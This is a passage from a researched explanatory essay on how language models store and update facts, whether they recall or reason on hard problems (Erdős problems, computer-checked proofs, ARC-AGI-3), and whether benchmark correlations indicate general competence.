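Later work has found a better remedy. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with three open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In the smallest, learning 8,000 new facts lowered accuracy on old ones by about 15 points. The researchers then added a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model, made early in the fine-tuning:

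loss = error on the training examples + difference from the frozen copy's predictions

With this penalty, called self-distillation, the model lost only about 2 points on old facts and learned nearly as many new ones as it did without the penalty. Limiting how much the weights themselves could change worked much less well.

To find out why models forget, Kaplan and colleagues taught the smallest model invented places and their countries. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes. The model learned a million facts of either kind perfectly. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned the realistic names, but by at most 4 points after it learned the codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, the model might place Milan in Greece too.

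Interference is a better explanation for this difference than lack of room. Similar names have similar internal vectors, so a change that links one name to Greece also pushes similar names towards Greece. Lack of room is unlikely to be the cause, because both sets contained the same number of facts. The countries of a million places also come to only about 8 million bits, while a model of this size could hold some 3 billion at 2 bits per weight.

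*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found another source of damage. The researchers taught models four kinds of fact about invented people, such as their university and degree subject. When all the training examples of one kind were new to the model, its accuracy on old facts of that kind fell by more than half. Keeping some familiar examples of the same kind reduced the loss, and adding a few near the end of training reversed much of it. Models trained on new facts paid less attention to the person's name in a question, which Dang and colleagues think caused the loss. This may be part of the same process, since a model that pays less attention to names will confuse people more easily.

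These experiments mostly used small models and short, isolated facts. They suggest that forgetting is avoidable, but not that a developer could safely repeat the process every day for years.

### Changing one fact

Editing methods try to change a single fact without retraining the model. The best-known approach, which Meng and colleagues used to move the Space Needle to Paris, treats a feed-forward layer as a set of keys and values. For Messi, the software takes the vector that reaches the layer at the end of his name, which serves as the key. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Inter Miami", and changes the layer's weights so that

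new weights × key = new value

while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

But one fact seldom changes alone. If Messi plays for Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of such consequences. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a false brother, Nicholas Carminowe, and the test then checks six things:

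| What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|
| Draw the logical consequence | Prince is now Carminowe's brother |
| Reason onwards from the new fact | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Reach the new fact from another starting point | The founder of Paisley Park Records now has a brother called Carminowe |
| Recognise another name for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother |
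| Keep other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
| Leave unrelated facts alone | Prince still has the same mother |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions whose answers the model could already produce, but average scores still ranged from 38 to 66 percent across the models and sets of facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", affected the model's other answers more consistently than writing it into the weights. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, this approach scored 29 points higher on average than the editing method.

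The models in that study are old, but some of the problem remains in newer work on editing. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J, another old model. On average, the methods correctly updated 63 percent of the facts that should have changed, but spoiled 65 percent of nearby facts that should have stayed the same. The researchers' own method improved both figures, partly by refusing edits that looked risky.

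Some failures come from the order in which a model works. To answer which club Argentina's captain at the 2022 World Cup plays for, the model first has to work out that the captain is Messi. By then it may have passed the layer that contains the edit about his club. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the same edit into several layers nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions. The gain was 15.5 points, which implies a final score of only about 32 percent.

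Even the success rates of editing depend heavily on the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to correct a Llama 2 model's mistakes on ordinary factual questions. The edited model then answered 38.5 percent of those questions correctly, or 61 percent with the best method. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96 percent.

The older tests supplied part of the answer. Suppose an edit was meant to teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. If the model began with the wrong first name, the test software replaced it with "Horacio" before the model produced the next word. The software also cut the reply off at the length of the right answer, which hid any nonsense that followed. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the success rate fell to about 10 percent.

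Direct editing has a further problem in models that reason before answering. *CRANE* (2026), a study of reasoning models that also read images, found that edits deep enough to carry over to new questions broke the format of the model's reasoning, while shallower edits did not carry over. Direct editing is therefore useful for research but a poor way to keep a model up to date.

### Rewriting a text many times

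A company might want a model to learn its manuals, which may state each fact only once. Training directly on such a small collection does little good. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) therefore used one model to write a lot of new text for another to learn from.

In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and ideas in each of 265 articles and short books, which totaled about 1.3 million tokens. It then wrote about how every pair and every group of three in each text was related, producing 455 million tokens, 350 times the original. After training on this new text, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights correctly answered 56.2 percent of multiple-choice questions about the original texts without access to them, up from 39.5 percent before.

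That is about 80 percent of the improvement from letting the model consult the texts while answering. Combining the two worked even better. But accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the amount of new text, so each equal gain required multiplying the amount of text by the same factor.

Variety mattered as well as quantity. Ordinary paraphrases of the same texts helped much less, because they presented the facts in the same relationships. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) connects this with the reversal curse, in which a model that always reads a fact in one direction may not be able to recall it in the other. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) similarly found that models could use a single new fact in more ways when they learned it as part of a background story than as a bare statement.

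### How many exposures people and models need

People can often learn a fact from one exposure. In 2014 the psychologist Matthias Gruber and colleagues showed volunteers the answers to trivia questions, each only once. In a surprise test the same day, the volunteers recalled about 71 percent of the answers they had been curious about and 54 percent of the others.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed roughly 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per weight. Fine-tuning a finished model can take fewer, since PaLM 2-S had learned all its new examples after 50 passes. But that result covers only the exact questions in the training set, and a model may not recall a fact learned this way when the question is worded differently.

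These figures measure different things. The volunteers had to remember a short list for less than a day and would have forgotten much of it within weeks. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model could hold when nearly full, which is harder than learning one more fact. Even allowing generously for these differences, people seem to need tens to hundreds of times fewer exposures than models do.

The totals differ even more. According to Yang, Band and colleagues, a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens of language, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, at least 150,000 times as many. This ratio overstates the gap in efficiency, because the model has learned far more facts than the child, and the child has also learned by seeing and doing things.

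A model can use a new fact after one exposure if the fact stays in its context window. For example, after reading once that Messi has moved to a new club, it can immediately work out which league he plays in. But it has no quick way to turn this temporary knowledge into lasting knowledge, which people do without special effort.

### Notes, files and user profiles

Chat products get around this by saving text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information from one conversation to the next. The software may keep a short profile of the user and insert it into each new conversation, or search old conversations as it would any other documents. Coding agents, which work on a software project over many sessions, often keep a file of notes and read it at the start of each session.

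If a user's profile includes a note that Messi plays for Inter Miami, the model will reliably get his club right. The user can also read, correct or delete the note, which is hard to do with a fact stored in the weights. Models reason better from a fact in the prompt than from one edited into their weights, so a good note may be more useful than a successful edit.

Saved notes don't fully replace learning. A person or the system has to choose what to save, usually before knowing what will matter. Notes can also become outdated, so a note that the user is training for a marathon may stay in the profile long after the race. Once there are too many notes to fit in the context window, the system has to search them and, as with any search, may miss a relevant one. A correction saved for one user also doesn't fix the model's error for anyone else.

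Skills are harder to save than facts. An agent can write down that a certain test fails on Mondays, and even the steps for fixing it. But an engineer who has worked on a program for a year also has a sense of where trouble is likely, and may never have put most of it into words.

### A separate store inside the model

Some researchers are trying to give models a separate place to store facts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a lookup table developed at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model uses the last two or three tokens it has read, such as the end of "Alexander the Great", to find entries in the table. Each entry is a vector, which the model scales down if it fits the context poorly and then adds to its own calculation.

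Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights, one of which kept 5.7 billion of them in such a table. When they switched the table off, that model's scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 percent of their previous level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 percent. The model had learned to work with the table, so removing it could disrupt the model in general. But the larger drop on factual tests suggests that much of the model's factual knowledge depended on the table.

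The table improved factual scores only slightly over the ordinary model of the same size, from 48.8 to 50.7 percent on TriviaQA. The gain on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, was larger, from 50.9 to 55.9 percent. Cheng and colleagues think that with the table, the early layers don't have to piece together familiar names, which leaves more layers for reasoning.

Engram does not yet offer a way to add a fact after training. Pre-training sets the table's entries along with the model's other weights. Each entry is a list of numbers that different phrases may share, so changing the entry for "Lionel Messi" would raise many of the same problems as editing a feed-forward layer. A separate store could make updates easier, but the published experiments test how well the table works, not how well it can be updated with new facts.

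### Does outside memory count as storage?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that models do not learn new facts after training, and in 2025 they gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term storage. They call long context windows and document search "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another. They write that long contexts require too much computation and cannot keep up with tasks that build on weeks of experience. Search retrieves facts from a database but does not give the system its own memory that grows with experience. They suggest adding a module that would continually adjust the model's weights instead.

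The best-known argument on the other side comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address as automatically as another person would remember it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts its contents. By that standard, a profile that the software loads into every conversation could reasonably count as part of the system's memory, though not of the model's weights.

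The practical disagreement is about whether a system will use a stored fact when nobody asks for it. Hendrycks and colleagues include tasks such as repeating a grocery list from an earlier conversation, which saved notes can handle easily. But they also expect a system to keep applying a user's rules, preferences and corrections without being prompted. For example, if a user once asked for all prices in euros, the system should use euros in a new budget without being reminded. A human assistant would probably remember the request on seeing the budget, but a system that relies on notes has to load the right note first.

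This is a weakness of outside memory, but it doesn't follow that facts have to be in the weights. Edited models also fail to apply new facts where they are relevant, and often do worse than models that have the fact in their prompt. A system's ability to use what it learned last week matters more to a user than whether the information is in the weights or in a file, and researchers can test that ability directly in both cases.

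## When a model solves a hard problem, is it recalling or reasoning?

Any leading model can give the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050. The correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model calculated it or recalled it, because many books tell the story of how the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss found this total as a schoolboy. Written steps don't show this either, since a model that has recalled 5,050 can still write out a calculation that leads to it.

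The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 137 is a better test of whether a model is reasoning. Few texts, if any, state that it is 9,453, so the model probably has to work it out. Even then, it may recall the formula n(n + 1)/2 and reason only about which number to put in. Most hard problems involve a similar mixture of recall and reasoning.

To distinguish recall from reasoning, researchers have changed the names or rules in familiar problems, looked for separate mechanisms inside models, and set problems that had no published answer. Comparing scores with and without thinking isn't enough, because thinking also helps models recall single facts.

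### Real names and invented names

*SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) presents two collections of documents with the same network of facts, one with real names and one with invented names. In the real version, Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver, which is named after George Vancouver. In the invented version, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, which is named after Altheon Metronis. A model may have stored the facts about Reynolds during training, but it can't have stored the ones about Veylan.

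The researchers started with a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database. A language model replaced each name with another of the same type, such as a city name with another plausible city name, and the researchers shifted every date by the same amount. A model then wrote the documents with the invented names first, which kept it from adding things it knew about the real people and places. The researchers then put the real names back to create a second collection with the same sentences.

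As a final check, the researchers told a model that the names were disguised and asked it to guess the real subject of each page. They removed every page whose subject it guessed correctly. More than 6,000 pages remained in each collection, covering 161,000 facts.

They then wrote 1,200 pairs of questions, such as "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" and the same question about Derek Veylan. Each question requires two to four facts from different pages. The benefit of stored knowledge is

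knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

The scores below measure how closely the wording of GPT-5-mini's answers matches the correct answers. A perfect score is 100.

| What the model could use | Real names | Invented names | Knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
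| All the necessary documents, mixed with others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

When GPT-5-mini had all the necessary documents, it answered questions about invented people slightly better than questions about real ones. The other three models did 5 to 10 points better with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge distracts models from the documents they are given. These results are good evidence that the models can combine facts they have never seen, at least in short chains.

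The advantage of real names appeared when the models had to find the facts themselves. With one search, the top five results included 56 percent of the documents they needed for real names but only 45 percent for invented ones. The search program used a language model to index the documents, and it may have handled unfamiliar names less well. So at least part of the gap comes from the search rather than the model's reasoning.

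In a second task, models had up to 30 steps to get from one page to another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target 50.8 percent of the time with real names and 19.8 percent with invented ones. Seeing the full pages raised its success rate with invented names to 30.6 percent but hardly changed its rate with real names.

One model, on its way to the page about the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent's page probably linked to pages about Brussels because Ghent is in Belgium. It had not read where Ghent is on any page it had visited, so it was reasoning from a fact it recalled. It could not have done this with an invented city. The gap in scores therefore measures how much models benefit from what they know, but doesn't mean that they solve the real version by recall alone.

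A model can also use stored knowledge in the invented world, where hospitals still employ doctors and parents are still born before their children. Gu and colleagues kept such general knowledge on purpose, because the questions would make little sense without it.

### Familiar tasks with new rules

An older approach keeps the task but changes its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used it to test four models on 11 tasks: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM-2. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 = 100.

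GPT-4 added two-digit numbers perfectly in base 10 but got only 23.4 percent right in base 9. It seemed to understand base 9, because it could name the next number about 90 percent of the time. Telling it to reason step by step raised its score to 38.6 percent, and adding 16 worked examples raised it to 88.4 percent. GPT-4 could therefore follow the general procedure in an unfamiliar base, but it needed a lot of help.

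GPT-4 did much better at arithmetic in base 8 than in base 9, although 9 is closer to 10. Base 8 is more common in computing, so it probably appears more often in the training text. When GPT-4 had to judge whether a sequence of chess moves was legal, its accuracy was 87.8 percent with the normal starting position but 53.6 percent, little better than guessing, with the knights and bishops swapped.

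Wu and colleagues concluded that models both reason and recite. Scores on most altered tasks were above chance, and models that did well under the normal rules usually did well under the new ones too. But a new rule can make a task harder as well as less familiar. A musician who knows a tune in one key may have to recall it in that key and then shift every note to play it in another. The researchers didn't test people, who would probably also make more mistakes in base 9, at least if they had to answer quickly.

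*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) applies the same idea to newer models. Its tests change values in a database to contradict the original data, then repeat the same questions. GPT-5.4-Mini was just as accurate at looking up a single altered value as an original one. But on the two harder levels, which required combining tables or longer reasoning, its accuracy fell by 10 and 19 points. Stronger models handled the longer reasoning better, but the changes still lowered their scores. Old facts may therefore still interfere with reasoning even when a model can read the new ones correctly.

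### Children, letters and symbols

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) compared models with children aged 7 to 9 on puzzles such as "if a b changes to a c, what does g h change to?" The expected answer is g i. The study repeated the puzzles with Greek letters and with a list of symbols in a fixed order, which was given to both the models and the people.

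| Who solved the puzzles | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did about equally well with all three alphabets, while every model did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. According to a December 2025 University of Amsterdam article about the study, lead researcher Claire Stevenson thinks AI models lack the insight that an alphabet is an ordered sequence.

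The test conditions don't support such a broad conclusion. The researchers limited each model's replies to 10 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning, whereas the children could think before answering. The models were also from 2024, although the university's article called them "today's leading AI models". The results are good evidence that those models could not reliably transfer the rule when they had to answer immediately.

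Newer models have done much better on a related test. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each model 1,200 puzzles using a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort got 99.2 percent right when the rules used neighbouring letters and 97.3 percent when they used every second letter. People in an earlier study averaged 51.5 percent on the second kind.

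Other recent models scored lower. GLM-5.3, for example, got 58.7 percent on the first kind and 29.5 percent on the second. The human score comes from a different experiment, so the comparison is rough. But given GPT-5.4's results, it is hard to argue that language models in general can't apply a familiar rule to an unfamiliar sequence.

### Looking for separate circuits

If recall and reasoning used different parts of a model, researchers might be able to tell from its internal activity which one it used to answer a question. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) looked for such parts using 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. One recall question asks for the capital of France. A reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning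 questions are puzzles that require inferring the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences.

The researchers recorded the activity of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that responded differently to recall questions and reasoning questions. Switching off the "recall" parts lowered recall accuracy by 15 percent and reasoning accuracy by 2 percent. Switching off the "reasoning" parts lowered reasoning accuracy by 14 percent and recall accuracy by 3 percent. Switching off random parts of the same size lowered each by 2 percent.

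This suggests that the model's parts specialise to some degree, but the experiment used only 30 questions of each kind, so 15 percent is just four or five questions. The model also kept most of its recall ability without its "recall" parts, so much of that ability must depend on other parts.

Fartale and colleagues' broader claim that deeper layers specialise in reasoning is weaker still, because two of the three layers they consistently classed as reasoning layers are near the start of the model. Their summary mentions three model families, but their setup describes only the Qwen model. The question about Paris is also a poor test of reasoning, because a model could recall the answer.

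Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested a simpler idea, that a single direction in a model's internal vectors separates reasoning from recall. Nabi gave 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and calculated

direction = average vector for mathematics problems − average vector for trivia questions

A new question's position along this direction predicted its group with 99.75 percent accuracy, but a program that looked only at the words was 96 percent accurate. The direction may therefore mostly separate mathematics from trivia, and Nabi warns against treating it as a general sign of reasoning.

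Nabi then examined a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. A new direction again separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it typically pointed about 63 degrees away from the old one. A detector built for one version of a model may therefore fail on the next. Nabi didn't change the model's activity along either direction, so the study can't show whether the direction affects the model's answers. Neither study offers a way to tell whether a leading model recalled a particular answer or worked it out.

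### The Erdős problems

Another approach is to give a model a problem that nobody has solved, but it can be hard to confirm that nobody has solved it. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that lists which are open. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-5 to search for existing solutions to problems listed as open and found ten.

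Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil later deleted the post. The website marked a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. The solution to problem 339, for example, was in a paper from 2003.

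The search was still valuable, because a mathematician who doesn't know a problem has been solved may spend months on it. The solution can also be hard to find by keyword, because a paper may use different terms, prove a more general result or never mention Erdős. Recognising it takes some reasoning, since the searcher has to see that the paper's theorem answers the question. GPT-5 could read far more papers than a person would have the patience for.

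The mistake was to treat finding an existing proof as evidence of being able to invent one. The mistake also shows why a claim that an AI system has solved an open problem needs a careful literature search, since a computer can check that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

### Answers that did not exist

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is not plausible that Claude recalled an overlooked solution, because anyone who had published a correct proof would have become famous.

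The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The check shows that Claude had not merely produced text that resembled a proof, as a model imitating mathematical writing easily can.

Alpöge guided Claude's approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof therefore doesn't show what Claude could have done without a mathematician's direction, but neither of them could have looked up the finished argument.

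AI has also helped produce new results about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. Because these improvements were new, the model could not have recalled them, though it could have recalled the earlier bounds.

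Such successes are a poor guide to how often a model succeeds, because companies have little reason to announce failures. A fixed set of new problems gives a better idea. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics research, and the model got the right final answer to 49. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day, while the model's answers cost less than three dollars each on average.

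The markers at first rejected several correct answers because the human solutions contained errors that the model had avoided. A model copying those solutions would have repeated the errors. But the problems were all well defined, and the methods for solving them may well be in published papers. The result is strong evidence that Astra can choose and carry out a method, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could decide which calculation a physicist should do next.

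### Old ideas in a new proof

A proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, shows how recall and reasoning can work together. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

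A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it relied on earlier human work without properly crediting it. The model could not have recalled the whole proof, because no one had completed it before, but it also didn't work everything out from first principles.

Human mathematicians also build on earlier results, but they usually know whose results they are using. A model's weights don't record sources, so a model can use a technique correctly without being able to say who developed it. That may explain the missing credit, although the people at OpenAI who released the proof could also have traced its sources. A model's ability to solve an unsolved problem depends partly on how much of the literature it can draw on.

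### Games without instructions

Knowledge of the literature is much less useful in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 game-like environments from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no rules or stated goal, so it has to work out how to win by trying things and observing what happens. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people playing the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a model that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

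When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading model it tried scored below 1 percent, R&D World reported. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that passes information between the game and the model) and 99.9 percent with another.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other harness, a provider adapter, preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's adapter.

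Many news reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent. That is still a large improvement in the model itself.

ChatGPT already uses the adapter's two settings, according to OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores*, so the adapter isn't specific to this test. The settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. People remember why they made their last move, so a test that discards most of a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the adapter better shows what people can do with the product.

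With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels it completed. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in OpenAI's announcement. But the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call it that. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with an adapter.

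Astra's notes help to explain its success. The foundation found that the model kept a compact record of each game, including where objects were and what each control did, and used it to plan its moves. The model learned these facts by playing, so it could not have recalled them from training.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but wrote that the key question was how robust this ability is (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Practice may also explain part of the score, since a developer can train a model on the public games or similar ones. Such a model would still have to discover the rules of each new game, but it might already have learned good ways to look for them.

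## Does better recall make a system generally competent?

Few of the several hundred questions on a medical licensing exam will come up again in the same form. Hospitals still hire students who pass, because they assume that someone who knows this much medicine can probably also examine a patient, notice an odd test result, and remember on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday.

People who know a lot of medicine are usually competent doctors, but the same may not be true of AI systems. People often assume it is when they conclude that a model is probably a competent doctor because it answers medical questions better than most doctors.

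### Why exams work for people

Exams predict human competence partly because people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. Psychologists measure this with correlations, where 0 means that two scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, as Ilić and Gignac (2024) note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. A single general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores.

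Exams also work because human candidates share many abilities that examiners don't need to check, such as remembering last week's meeting. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023, but without saved notes it kept nothing from one conversation to the next.

Even among people, job knowledge predicts job performance only moderately. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of hiring research and put the correlation between job knowledge tests and later performance at about 0.40. At that correlation, the tests account for about 16 percent of the variation in performance.

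### Models' scores also go together

Language models that do well on one standard test usually do well on others, which is a good reason to think that strong recall might indicate general competence in machines. Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. The scores were positively correlated, and a general factor fitted them well. Larger models scored higher on that factor, though each increase in size helped less than the one before.

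The researchers started with 3,862 models from a public website, but many were slightly altered copies of one another. Counting them all would have been like testing the same person repeatedly, so they removed models with similar names and sizes. Larger samples gave much the same result.

It is less clear what the tests measured. In HellaSwag, one of the "reasoning" tests, the model picks which of four sentences most plausibly continues a story, such as one about a dog trying to avoid a bath. Training a model to predict text gives it a lot of practice at this. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, by which they mean expertise gained through training.

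Studies of stronger models found the same pattern. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one underlying dimension accounted for about half the variation in scores, close to the human figure.

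That analysis filled in many missing scores from the results of similar models, which probably made the data look more uniform than they were. Still, someone choosing between two models can reasonably expect the one with better science scores to be better at programming too.

### Why correlation does not show that knowledge produces reasoning

Two abilities can be correlated because both depend on something else. For models, an obvious candidate is the developer's resources, such as computing power, data and staff. Suppose knowledge and reasoning each depend partly on these resources and partly on unrelated influences, and neither affects the other. If resources matter equally for both,

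correlation = variation due to resources / total variation

If resources account for 70 percent of the variation in each ability, the correlation will be 0.7, even though knowing more doesn't improve reasoning. The correlation will be smaller in a group of models with similar budgets. If the standard deviation of resources is halved and everything else stays the same, it falls to about 0.37.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

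In people, as in models, a correlation between two abilities does not prove that one produces the other. An employer can still rely on the correlation without knowing its cause, as long as it holds for the next applicant. In models, the correlation may depend on what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which a single ability improves performance on everything, from a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

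There is some evidence that developers' choices affect which tasks a model does well. After removing the general dimension, Epoch AI found a weaker second one. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on coding agents. But this second dimension was only borderline significant.

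Newer models also have uneven strengths. At its release, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's combined index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 points to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). That three-point gap may mean little. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of more than 4,000 models from a different public ranking, found substantial measurement noise in combined scores.

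A bigger problem is that factor analysis can only detect differences between models. If every model scores zero on an ability, that ability doesn't correlate with anything and drops out of the analysis. A general factor could therefore appear strong even if none of the models can remember their users from one day to the next.

Finding a general factor in a group also doesn't show how capable that group is. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities. Researchers have reported such factors in dogs and deer, but this doesn't imply that either species is competent at the range of tasks people can do.

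Cases where only one ability changes are more informative. In Li's study, newer models answered hard science questions much better than older models of the same size, but they didn't recall noticeably more obscure facts. Storage can still help reasoning, since Cheng and colleagues' lookup table raised scores on hard reasoning tasks more than on trivia.

### GPT-5's ten scores

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities separately against the standard of a well-educated adult. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100.

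| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored 8 points for knowledge and none for reasoning, so by this measure a system can have nearly all the knowledge of an educated adult while lacking other abilities, such as reasoning. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, and only one of those points came from knowledge.

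Both observations depend on the scoring. The knowledge tasks cover what educated adults commonly know, so a model gets no extra credit for being able to discuss medieval sieges in five languages. GPT-4's zero for reasoning means only that it earned no points on this particular set of tasks, not that it couldn't reason at all. Wu and colleagues found that it could add numbers in base 9 fairly well after seeing enough examples.

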